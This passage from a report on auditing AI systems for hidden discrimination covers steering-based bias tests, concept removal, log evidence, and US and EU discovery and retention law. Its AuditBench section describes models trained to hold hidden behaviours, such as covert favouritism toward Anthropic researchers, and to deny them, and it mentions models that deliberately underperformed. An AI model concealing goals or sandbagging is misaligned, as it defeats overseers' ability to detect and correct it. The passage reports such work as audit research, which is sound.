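Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ measures how strongly the text already carries the concept compared with neutral text. Subtracting ρv̂ therefore brings every case to the same neutral point. The researchers varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, ran the remaining layers to get the model's decision, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measures the model's sensitivity to the concept, and it should be zero if gender plays no part in the decision.

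Black-box tests that changed the stated gender, the dialect or the first name in the prompt provided a comparison. On admissions and medical diagnosis, both methods found little bias in most models, which suggests that steering doesn't produce a bias wherever an auditor looks for one. The results differed on credit scoring. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama-3.1-8B predicted bad credit for men and women at rates only 0.7 percentage points apart. Steering gave a slope of 5.1 points, to the disadvantage of men.

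The trials produced the largest disagreement. In the table, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, in percentage points.

| Model | Black-box, dialect | Black-box, stated race | Steering, vector from dialect | Steering, vector from a second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
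| Saul-7B (law) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Varying only the dialect would have revealed little bias in most of these models, but steering towards the concept "Black" raised convictions in all four. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is the more robust method, because two vectors from different datasets always agreed on the direction of the bias. That agreement counts in steering's favour, but a prompt that calls the defendant a Black man is also a real input, and it made all four models convict less often. Steering may have measured a response that the models override, or even reverse, when race is stated openly. Which result matters to a defendant depends on what the case file contains, including whether it states their race.

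The sizes are also less certain than the directions. Saul-7B's sensitivity fell from 19.7 to 4.6 with the second vector, probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because a slope measures the change from the neutral point to one end of the range, while a black-box score measures the gap between two groups.

The best support for the method comes from a further black-box test of credit scoring. The researchers replaced the stated gender with first names, using US records of how often parents give each name to girls. With the most strongly gendered names, Llama-3.1-8B's gap grew to 4.3 points, close to the 5.1 points from steering. In the finance model, the stated-gender test had suggested a small bias against women, but the name test and steering both showed a bias against men. Steering had therefore detected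 a dependence that ordinary inputs could trigger, though an auditor without the weights could also have found it if she had thought of using names.

Steering could also have changed how the model used the rest of the profile. To check, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in Llama's credit decisions came from each item in the profile. Credit history accounted for 33% before steering and 34% during it, and the shares for the other main items changed just as little. In other models, inserting names changed some shares by up to seven percentage points.

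### Does the model use the attribute in ordinary operation?

Suppose an auditor uses a steering vector to strengthen "female" inside a model, and the model's decision on a loan changes. This shows that the model responds to her intervention, but not that anything similar happens when it reads a woman's application. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a steering vector as a "control handle". It may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. They argue that a researcher needs more evidence to claim that the model computes with the concept, for example that the vector works on different kinds of text and affects only a narrow part of the model's activity.

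*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines two tasks on which steering worked well, including translation from English to Spanish. The researchers measured how much the hidden state changed when a good prompt led the model to do the task without steering. The steering vectors that worked were 26 times as large as that change in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the size of that change, steering had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so an auditor should also test a vector for an irrelevant concept as a placebo.

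Another intervention in the same paper did change the values the model computed from. The researchers trained models to keep a running record of their position in a sequence of moves, then altered the internal value of one entry but not the written record. The models applied the next move to the altered value in 80% to 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The researchers could check this because they knew exactly what each move should do, but nobody has such a rule for how an altered value for gender should change a credit decision.

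Cyberey and colleagues set the limits of λ from ordinary sentences, which reduced the risk of steering the model unnaturally far. But those sentences described gender stereotypes, and the researchers acknowledge that the limits may not suit the inputs of a real audit. An auditor could measure ρ for real applications from men and women and steer only as far as the two groups normally differ. If the decision still changed, there would be a much stronger case that the model uses gender in practice.

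Removing a concept from a model tests something closer to what a claimant needs to prove, because it starts from an existing gap in outcomes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants and warned them against bias. When the prompts also included realistic details, such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12% appeared in interview rates, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. In the open models, Karvonen and Marks then set the race and gender signals in every hidden state to the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%.

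The intervention nearly eliminated gaps that nobody had steered the models to create, which is good evidence that the models had been using race and gender, or something closely tied to them. Where there had been no bias, the intervention changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%, so it probably didn't close the gaps by disrupting the models' decisions generally. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but the researchers had derived the race direction from a separate dataset, so it is less likely to have captured prestige. The models' written reasoning would not have helped an auditor, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

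### Searching for a planted objective

All of these tests begin with a suspected attribute. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder case in which the auditor knows only that something may be wrong. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The auditors were AI agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each could chat with the model, and most had one extra tool. An agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

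| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not examine the model's internals, though they required more control over it than an ordinary chat app gives. Honesty steering worsened the agents' results because the models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. Other white-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models. On models trained more strongly not to confess, agents with white-box tools did slightly worse on average than agents that could only chat.

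One planted behaviour was a covert advantage for a class of users. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, and no white-box tool helped. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agents to run matched tests of how the model treated people from different laboratories, and they identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

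Inside access can still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite two auditing games from 2025 with human teams. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective, and the team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, which is close to the problem a disadvantaged user faces. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of white-box tools.

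Query access may be enough to audit some systems. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that a language model with a calculator completed a routine audit of clinical prediction networks without the model files. A few lines of code performed as well as the language model once a person knew what kind of problem to look for.

### Sharing an audit among many parties

A provider could treat auditors it recognises differently from its ordinary users. A single auditor also rarely has enough realistic queries, because patient records and job applications are private. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., October 2026) proposes sharing the work among hospitals, employers and civil-society groups, each using its own cases. The method, Auditopus, is a black-box test, so it needs no access to the model's weights.

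Each auditor sends the others only four counts: A and B, the numbers of queries about two groups, and a and b, the numbers that received a positive decision. The auditors add up all the counts and calculate

gap = a/A − b/B

Adding counts is safer than averaging each auditor's gap, because a hospital with very few patients from one group can get a misleading gap. The model passes if the final gap is at most five percentage points in either direction.

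An auditor working for the provider can invent its counts, so Auditopus runs in rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones. New counts that differ by S standard deviations get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a difference of three standard deviations cuts the weight to one sixteenth of normal. An honest hospital with unusual patients keeps its influence because its counts stay consistent from round to round.

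In simulations of occupation prediction, 20 honest auditors worked alongside between one and 19 dishonest ones. All three models were unfair by the five-point standard, but they passed 97% of audits without a defence and 3% with Auditopus. With Auditopus, only the model closest to the limit ever passed, and it did so in 20% of audits when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest.

These results depend on generous assumptions: that the auditors know one another's identities, the dishonest ones don't coordinate, the honest ones' queries together represent the whole population, and the provider answers audit queries like any others. The paper also concedes that consistent liars can evade detectors based on past behaviour, though it argues that they could then no longer adapt their lies.

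A more basic problem is that the gap doesn't take the correct answer into account. In the most unfair case, the model classified 30% of the women in healthcare as nurses and 3% of the men. A perfectly accurate model would also show a gap if a larger share of the women in the data really were nurses. The researchers say their method extends to measures that account for the correct answer, and a claimant would usually need one of those to prove a disadvantage.

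### Is it the deployed model?

An auditor who has inspected a model's weights must still show that users' answers come from those weights. For open models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor sends a prompt once to the live service and many times to her own copy, then ranks the live answer among her copy's answers by a numerical score. If the two models are the same, the live answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating all those reference answers by measuring how probable each live answer is under the claimed model.

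A mismatch doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. *API-TAIL* notes that different serving software can change the output even when the weights stay the same. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests compare the live service with one fixed configuration, although the provider may be authorized to change the settings. A match is also limited evidence. *KBF* (2026), which compares resellers with the official service, says that its method identifies the service as a whole and not the weights alone. For a closed model, an inspector could save answers to ordinary prompts while she has access and later compare them with what real customers receive. She would need accounts from each class of user, because a router may send some classes to a different model.

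### What the weights leave out

An inspector who compared the weights of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have found no difference, even while AI developers were getting deliberately weakened answers from Fable 5. Likewise, if the system prompt, the router or an account flag causes the tax chatbot's bad answers, its model may pass every white-box test.

When the cause is in the weights, inspection is most useful for linking the harm to the class, because it can separate an attribute from some of the traits that correlate with it. This could be particularly useful in a European claim of direct discrimination, but it is much weaker evidence of intent. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their agents may have found problems that were already in Llama before anyone planted a behaviour, and a real auditor has no list of planted behaviours to check against. Since a model may have problems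 that nobody planted, CrowdStrike's suspicion that DeepSeek-R1 accidentally learned to write worse code for Tibet is plausible. To tell an accident from a plan, an investigator would have to find out what training data the company chose and why.

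## Server logs and the records a company keeps

Routers, account flags and system prompts usually leave a trace in the company's server logs, the records its software writes as it handles each request. An outside tester has to provoke the treatment she suspects, whereas someone with the logs can look up whether it happened to real customers and how often. What the logs show depends on what the engineers chose to record. Engineers usually design logs for finding faults and calculating bills, and may have had no reason to record which customers got which version of a prompt.

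### What a log has to contain

Suppose a court-appointed expert obtains the tax chatbot's logs for March. A log that could prove differential treatment would need entries like this invented one:

| Field | Invented entry | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 | Matches the request to software changes and outages |
| Account and tier | Account 48213, paid plan | Links one customer's requests and rules out a cheaper plan as the cause |
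| Model selected and model used | Large; small | Reveals routing |
| System-prompt version | 112 | Identifies the standing instructions |
| Classifier score | 0.83, against a threshold of 0.70 | Explains why the software acted |
| Intervention | Rerouted because of a "basic questions" flag | Separates a rule from an ordinary bad answer |
| Experiment arm | None | Rules out an A/B test |
| Notice to user | None | Bears on concealment |
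| Request and output | A question about childcare costs; an answer that omits a tax credit | Lets an expert judge the answer and run the request again |

Companies often log the model's name, but the name can't show whether someone intervened without replacing the model. If Anthropic's hidden limit had weakened an answer from Claude Fable 5, a log with only the model's name would still have listed Fable 5.

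### From raw log to finding

Suppose the March log contains 100,000 questions from paying customers. The expert knows that 20,000 came from immigrants, because customers enter the year they moved to the country in their tax profiles. The expert can establish a difference in treatment, because the software sent 50% of the immigrants' questions to the small model and 10% of everyone else's.

Tax advisers then grade a random sample of answers without knowing who asked or which model replied. They find errors in 20% of the small model's answers and 5% of the large model's. If those rates hold for both groups, immigrants get a wrong answer 12.5% of the time (half of 20% plus half of 5%) and other customers 6.5%. But the routing may not be responsible, because many immigrants have income in two countries and the large model might have got their questions wrong too.

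To find out, the expert replays 400 of the immigrants' rerouted questions, one per account, on a preserved copy of the system, once with the flag and once without it. The chat history, prompt version and settings stay the same. With the flag, 80 answers contain errors, and without it, 24 do. The system gets 16 questions wrong both times, 64 only with the flag and 8 only without it. If the flag made no difference, the 72 questions it got wrong only once would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of √72 / 2, or about 4.2. The 64 errors that occurred only with the flag are 28 more than the expected 36. That is a difference of 6.6 standard deviations, far more than the two or three that made the Supreme Court doubt chance in *Hazelwood*.

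The run with the flag in place also tests whether the copy is accurate. If that run's error rate were far from the 20% in the original log, the copy would probably differ from the system customers used.

The expert still has to explain why immigrants' accounts carry the flag more often. Older log entries contain the messages that triggered it and the classifier's scores. She has an editor correct the grammar in those messages without changing the tax content, then runs the classifier again. If most of the scores fall below the 0.70 threshold, non-native grammar caused the flag and acted as a proxy for immigrant status. The log is much less useful as evidence of intent. It may record when the rule took effect, and perhaps whether any employee opened a report comparing the two groups, but it seldom records why someone wrote the rule.

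To replay an old conversation, the company must have kept its text, the old model, the prompt, the customer's stored memory and any web pages the chatbot had looked up. The replay covers a single turn, so it is a good test of one answer. It is a rougher guide to what the customer lost over the whole conversation, because a better first answer might have led them to ask a different second question.

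### The Codex logs

Some software also keeps a log on the user's own computer. In February 2026, one of these logs confirmed a user's suspicion that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was sending requests to a different model from the one selected. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user, a subscriber, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber switched on detailed logging, and the log listed the model for a response completed on 12 February as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

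OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, explains why some GPT-5.3-Codex traffic was sent to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety rules, so the company used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity.

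At that stage OpenAI was applying safety checks to whole accounts, so a flagged developer might have received the older model even for a harmless request. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Checking accounts directly creates a class of users, unlike Anthropic's hidden limit, which targeted a type of request.

When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of Codex's command-line program notified users of the switch, and the company promised to add notices elsewhere within days. Until then, it concealed the switch from many users in the weak sense but not the strong one, because it left the older model's name in a log that any user could read.

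The log line proved which model had answered but not why. In OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user suspected that the company was running A/B tests with different models, which would have produced the same line. The classifier score and experiment arm could have settled the question, but they were on OpenAI's servers. A commenter in the Hacker News thread reports that the rerouting came back after identity verification. That conflicts with OpenAI's account of how to regain access, though a single report could reflect a delay or a mistake.

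OpenAI's server supplied the model name in that line, so the name is credible for the same reason as Anthropic's admission. A log that named the expected model would be weaker evidence that nothing had happened.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Users can't see the logs on a company's servers, but a US court can order the company to produce them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. The most important example for chatbots is the copyright case that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. Other publishers later sued too. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

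Data Privacy and Security Insider recounts the dispute. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, and in July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026.

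OpenAI's main objection was privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes its argument that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". Judge Wang accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found enough protection in the reduced sample, the removal of identities and a protective order limiting how lawyers may use the material. OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps. Judge Stein thought the privacy interests there were far greater, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

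Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users, and that the judge put too much faith in anonymisation. The worry is reasonable because people type names, illnesses and employers into their chats. In the passage quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Judge Stein held only that the rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so another judge could strike a different balance.

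Judge Wang's reasoning on relevance could help people claiming covert disadvantage. The judge held that conversations without any copied articles might still be relevant, because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. In a discrimination case, the conversations of well-served users would matter even more, since those users are the comparison group. If the tax chatbot's owner handed over only the bad answers it found in its own search, nobody could calculate the gap in answer quality between the groups.

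The sample also needs to be large enough to include rare interventions. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit affected 0.03% of traffic. An intervention that affected the same share of conversations would appear about 6,000 times in a random sample of 20 million. If the log recorded interventions, an investigator could find them all with one search.

Each log in the OpenAI sample is a whole conversation, which helps with a replay because a replay needs the earlier turns. *OpenAI slams court order* reports the company's estimate that the sample could contain up to 80 million exchanges. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and the Enterprise version. Without Enterprise chats, it would be useless for comparing consumers with large business customers.

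On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes the conversations as "recently discovered" and says the judge left the privacy arrangements to a confidential conference. Logs from before an intervention provide a baseline. The expert on the tax chatbot would want logs from the month before the router went live, because the router could not have caused any gap between immigrants and other customers in that month.

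### When removing identities removes the class

OpenAI redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that Judge Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo the work with lighter redactions, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. The publishers later put the total at about 19 billion automatic redactions, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in the Russian technology site article *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, which would average 950 per conversation. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises filings in which the publishers complained that the redactions hid the names of news outlets and journalists, which they needed for their searches.

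If a company removes personal details from its logs, a copyright plaintiff can still compare the remaining text with her articles. Someone with a discrimination claim may have nothing to compare, because names, birth dates, addresses and employers are often the only signs of a user's class. Without the tax profiles, the expert would have 100,000 questions and no reliable way to tell which came from immigrants. If the company also gave every conversation a new random code, she couldn't see that one account had been flagged for months.

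The company can remove users' names from its records and still keep track of which class each user belongs to. Before it deletes the names, it can give each account a permanent code and a label, such as "group 1" for immigrants and "group 2" for everyone else. It is better if the expert doesn't learn which group is which until she has finished the analysis.

This works only if the company knows each user's class and labels it honestly. Otherwise a trusted intermediary, such as a university or a court-appointed expert, can collect the class from a survey of users and join it to the logs. The company would send the logs with coded account numbers, so it would not learn its customers' ethnicity. The intermediary would pass on only the totals for each group, so the claimant would see no chats. The codes have to depend on a secret key, because anyone with a list of email addresses could run them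 through a public formula and match the results. The intermediary should also withhold totals for very small groups, since the only Tibetan customer on the business plan, for example, would be easy to identify.

In Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, an outside contractor looks at users' first names and profile photos and records what race other people would probably perceive. Airbnb then analyses these labels without the users' identities. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Perceived race is the right measure when hosts react to a photo, but it would be a poor guide to how software treats users if the software reacts to their grammar.

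### Guessing the class from a proxy

If nobody can ask the users, an investigator can estimate their class. A common method for race in the United States combines surname and neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population live in a particular area. Multiplying the surname and area percentages for each race gives products in a ratio of two to one, so someone with that surname in that area has about a two-thirds chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

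Mistakes in these guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Take two groups of equal size, immigrants with 20% wrong answers and others with 10%, and suppose the investigator mislabels 20% of each group at random. The people she labels as immigrants are then 80% immigrants and 20% others, so their error rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18%. The people she labels as others have a rate of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12%. The true gap of 10 points appears as 6. In general, for equal groups and a mislabelling rate e,

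apparent gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

The effect is worse when the class is a minority, because the mislabelled members of the majority then swamp it.

| Immigrants' share of all users | Share of labelled immigrants who really are immigrants | Apparent gap when the true gap is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 6.0 points |
| 25% | 57% | 4.9 points |
| 10% | 31% | 2.8 points |

An investigator who knows the mislabelling rate can correct for it. If the groups are equal in size and the rate is 20%, she divides the measured gap of 6 points by 0.6 to get the true gap of 10. But if the rate is really 15%, the true gap is only 8.6 points, and if it is 25%, the gap is 12. She should therefore ask a random sample of users which group they belong to and check her guesses against their answers. She also needs about 2.8 times as much data as she would with correct labels, because a gap of 6 points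 is harder to distinguish from chance than one of 10.

The correction fails if the labeling mistakes are related to how the software treats users. Suppose the router reroutes half of all questions with non-native grammar and a tenth of the rest, whoever wrote them, and the investigator also uses grammar to guess who is an immigrant. If 80% of immigrants and 20% of other users write that way, the true rerouting rates are 42% and 18%, a gap of 24 points. The investigator's labels would show a gap of 40 points, and the usual correction would raise it to 67. The FTC's objection that investigators infer the disparity itself would be fair here, though random mistakes would help the defendant by shrinking the measured gap. The investigator can reduce the risk of exaggerating the gap by choosing a proxy that the software doesn't use.

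Server logs show which users are on the free tier, and unredacted email domains often show which ones work for a competitor. Members of protected groups are harder to identify, especially in the EU, where data protection law normally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity or health without a special justification. The EU's AI Act makes a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias.

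### How long companies must keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or access to public benefits, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year.

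| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses such as hiring and credit | Automatic logs | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Automatic logs | Six months | 2 August 2028 |
| California's employment rules | Data from automated decisions, and personnel records | Four years | 1 October 2025 |
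| US federal rules for private employers | Job applications and personnel records | One year | In force |
| US federal rules for consumer lenders | Credit applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months | In force |

California's rules are the most useful of these for a claimant today. They cover the inputs to an automated decision as well as the results, and they require companies to keep records for four years, which is longer than the three years a worker has to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. The EU's six-month period is short, because people may take longer than that even to suspect an algorithm. Systems already on the EU market when the new duties begin are also mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

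The AI Act doesn't prescribe the fields in the table at the start of this section. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it requires specific details only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. A company might therefore comply with a log that omits the experiment arm. An ordinary consumer tax chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner might have no duty under the Act to keep logs.

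Investigators may need old records, but the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A company can partly reconcile these demands by deleting the text of conversations early and keeping short technical fields, such as the model used and the intervention, for longer. An investigator could still calculate how often each group was rerouted but could no longer judge the answers.

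### Deletion

In the United States, a company must stop routinely deleting relevant data once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The news publishers suing OpenAI say it did not. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that they allege OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after The Times sued. They also allege two spikes of mass deletion, which OpenAI attributed to technical issues. They further accuse OpenAI of selectively preserving data from accounts named in their complaints, which could help it argue that the publishers had coaxed ChatGPT into copying their work.

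Losing a random third of the logs would do little harm to a statistical comparison. Selective losses are worse, and users can cause them even if the company does nothing wrong. Suppose immigrants get wrong answers 20% of the time and others 10%, and half the people in each group who get a wrong answer delete the chat. In the surviving logs, 11.1% of answers to immigrants and 5.3% of answers to others would be wrong, so the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to less than 6.

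In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended that duty from 26 September, by agreement between the parties. OpenAI must still keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also go on saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers chose. These terms may suit a copyright case, but they exclude most of the European data needed to compare Europeans with Americans.

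Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and the evidence can't be replaced. Ordinarily the court may only repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, or even decide the case. In News Plaintiffs' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the publishers ask for such remedies and want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They also say that OpenAI concealed two older samples of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, which it had already searched while building its filter. Together the samples match the 88 million in the March order. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's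 *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the case was still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment in early November.

The requirement of intent is a serious obstacle for someone claiming covert disadvantage. A company that never logged its interventions has destroyed nothing, and one that deletes its logs every 30 days under a published policy can say it does so for privacy. A claimant should send a written demand to preserve the logs as soon as she suspects a problem, and name the fields she needs. If the company keeps deleting them after that, it will be harder for it to argue that the loss was innocent.

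### Detecting altered logs

An edited log can be more misleading than a missing one. A company can make later edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. It calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

codeₙ = H(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes "small model" to "large model" in entry 500, the code for that entry no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. The company could still rewrite the entire chain on its own servers, so it has to deposit the latest code with an outsider, perhaps once a day. A court could then recalculate the chain and compare the result with the deposited code.

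This doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every request was logged. To help with missing entries, the chatbot could give users a signed receipt code for each answer, and users could later check whether their codes appear in the log. To allow deletion under privacy law, the company can store the text separately and chain only a code calculated from the text and a random number. When it deletes the text and the number, the code remains, so an auditor can still see that an entry existed and count the deleted entries. The AI Act's logging articles require none of these measures.

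## Court-ordered disclosure and internal documents

A log can show that a tax chatbot sent immigrants' questions to a weaker model. The company's reasons for doing so are more likely to be in emails, chat messages and test reports. In the United States, a claimant can obtain these documents through discovery, but only after making a credible accusation without them.

### From suspicion to documents

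A user of the tax chatbot may have trouble getting into court because many terms of service require private arbitration, which usually allows much less discovery than a lawsuit.

If she can sue, her complaint has to contain facts that make the claim plausible and not merely possible, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The company will usually move to dismiss. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls this motion a legal "So what?", because the company argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if everything in the complaint is true. The judge doesn't weigh the evidence at this stage, so a small matched test or one line from a log may be enough to get the case into discovery, even if it wouldn't win at trial.

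The claimant can then send written questions and requests for documents, and question employees under oath. She can also subpoena outsiders, such as the company's customers. Everything she seeks must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. For the tax chatbot, she might request the router's design documents, the results of any experiments with it, error rates for different groups of customers, and complaints from immigrants.

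If the company refuses a disclosure request, the two sides have to try to resolve the disagreement before the plaintiff files a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order disclosure. A company that withholds documents as privileged, for example because they contain legal advice, must list them in a privilege log so that the plaintiff can challenge the claim.

A protective order typically limits the most sensitive material to the claimant's lawyers and outside experts. Source code gets the tightest protection. An expert often has to read it on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. The code's version history can be more useful than the code itself because it records who added a rule and when, often with a comment. If the treatment comes from the model's weights, the expert will instead need the training data, the company's evaluations and permission to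 run the model.

The first batch of documents is rarely complete. In a copyright suit by authors against Meta, a judge ordered further searches in August 2025. According to the plaintiffs' filing, *Kadrey v Meta request for additional discovery* (2026), Meta kept producing new material until October, and in November it disclosed that another employee had downloaded files from a pirate library.

### Mobley's claims against Workday

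*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important attempt so far to use discovery against an allegedly discriminatory AI system. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and got none. He sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

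Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint, which did not explain Workday's role or identify a practice that caused the disparity. In July 2024, she let the disparate impact claims in his second complaint proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her reasons. Mobley said he was qualified for all the jobs, and some rejections had arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his application. Together with the allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, this made it plausible that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. Bloomberg Government reported that the EEOC had supported Mobley, relying on guidance about AI that it later deleted.

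A hundred rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers using Workday's recruiting software received 356 million applications and made 27 million offers, an average success rate of 7.6%. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, the probability of 100 failures would be 0.924¹⁰⁰, or about 0.04%. But if his chance was 3%, perhaps because he applied for popular jobs, the probability rises to about 5%. Many people send out 100 applications, and some of them will fail every time through bad luck. An overnight rejection could also come from an employer's own rule, such as a required licence. The pattern was still enough to support a plausible inference, which was all Judge Lin needed.

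The judge's dismissal of the intentional-discrimination claims made the case against Workday easier to prove but limited discovery, because documents about the company's motives are less relevant to a claim that doesn't depend on motive.

### The 2025 collective certification

Mobley then asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants too. US age-discrimination law uses a "collective action", which each person has to opt into, unlike a class action, which usually includes everyone who doesn't opt out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied since September 2020.

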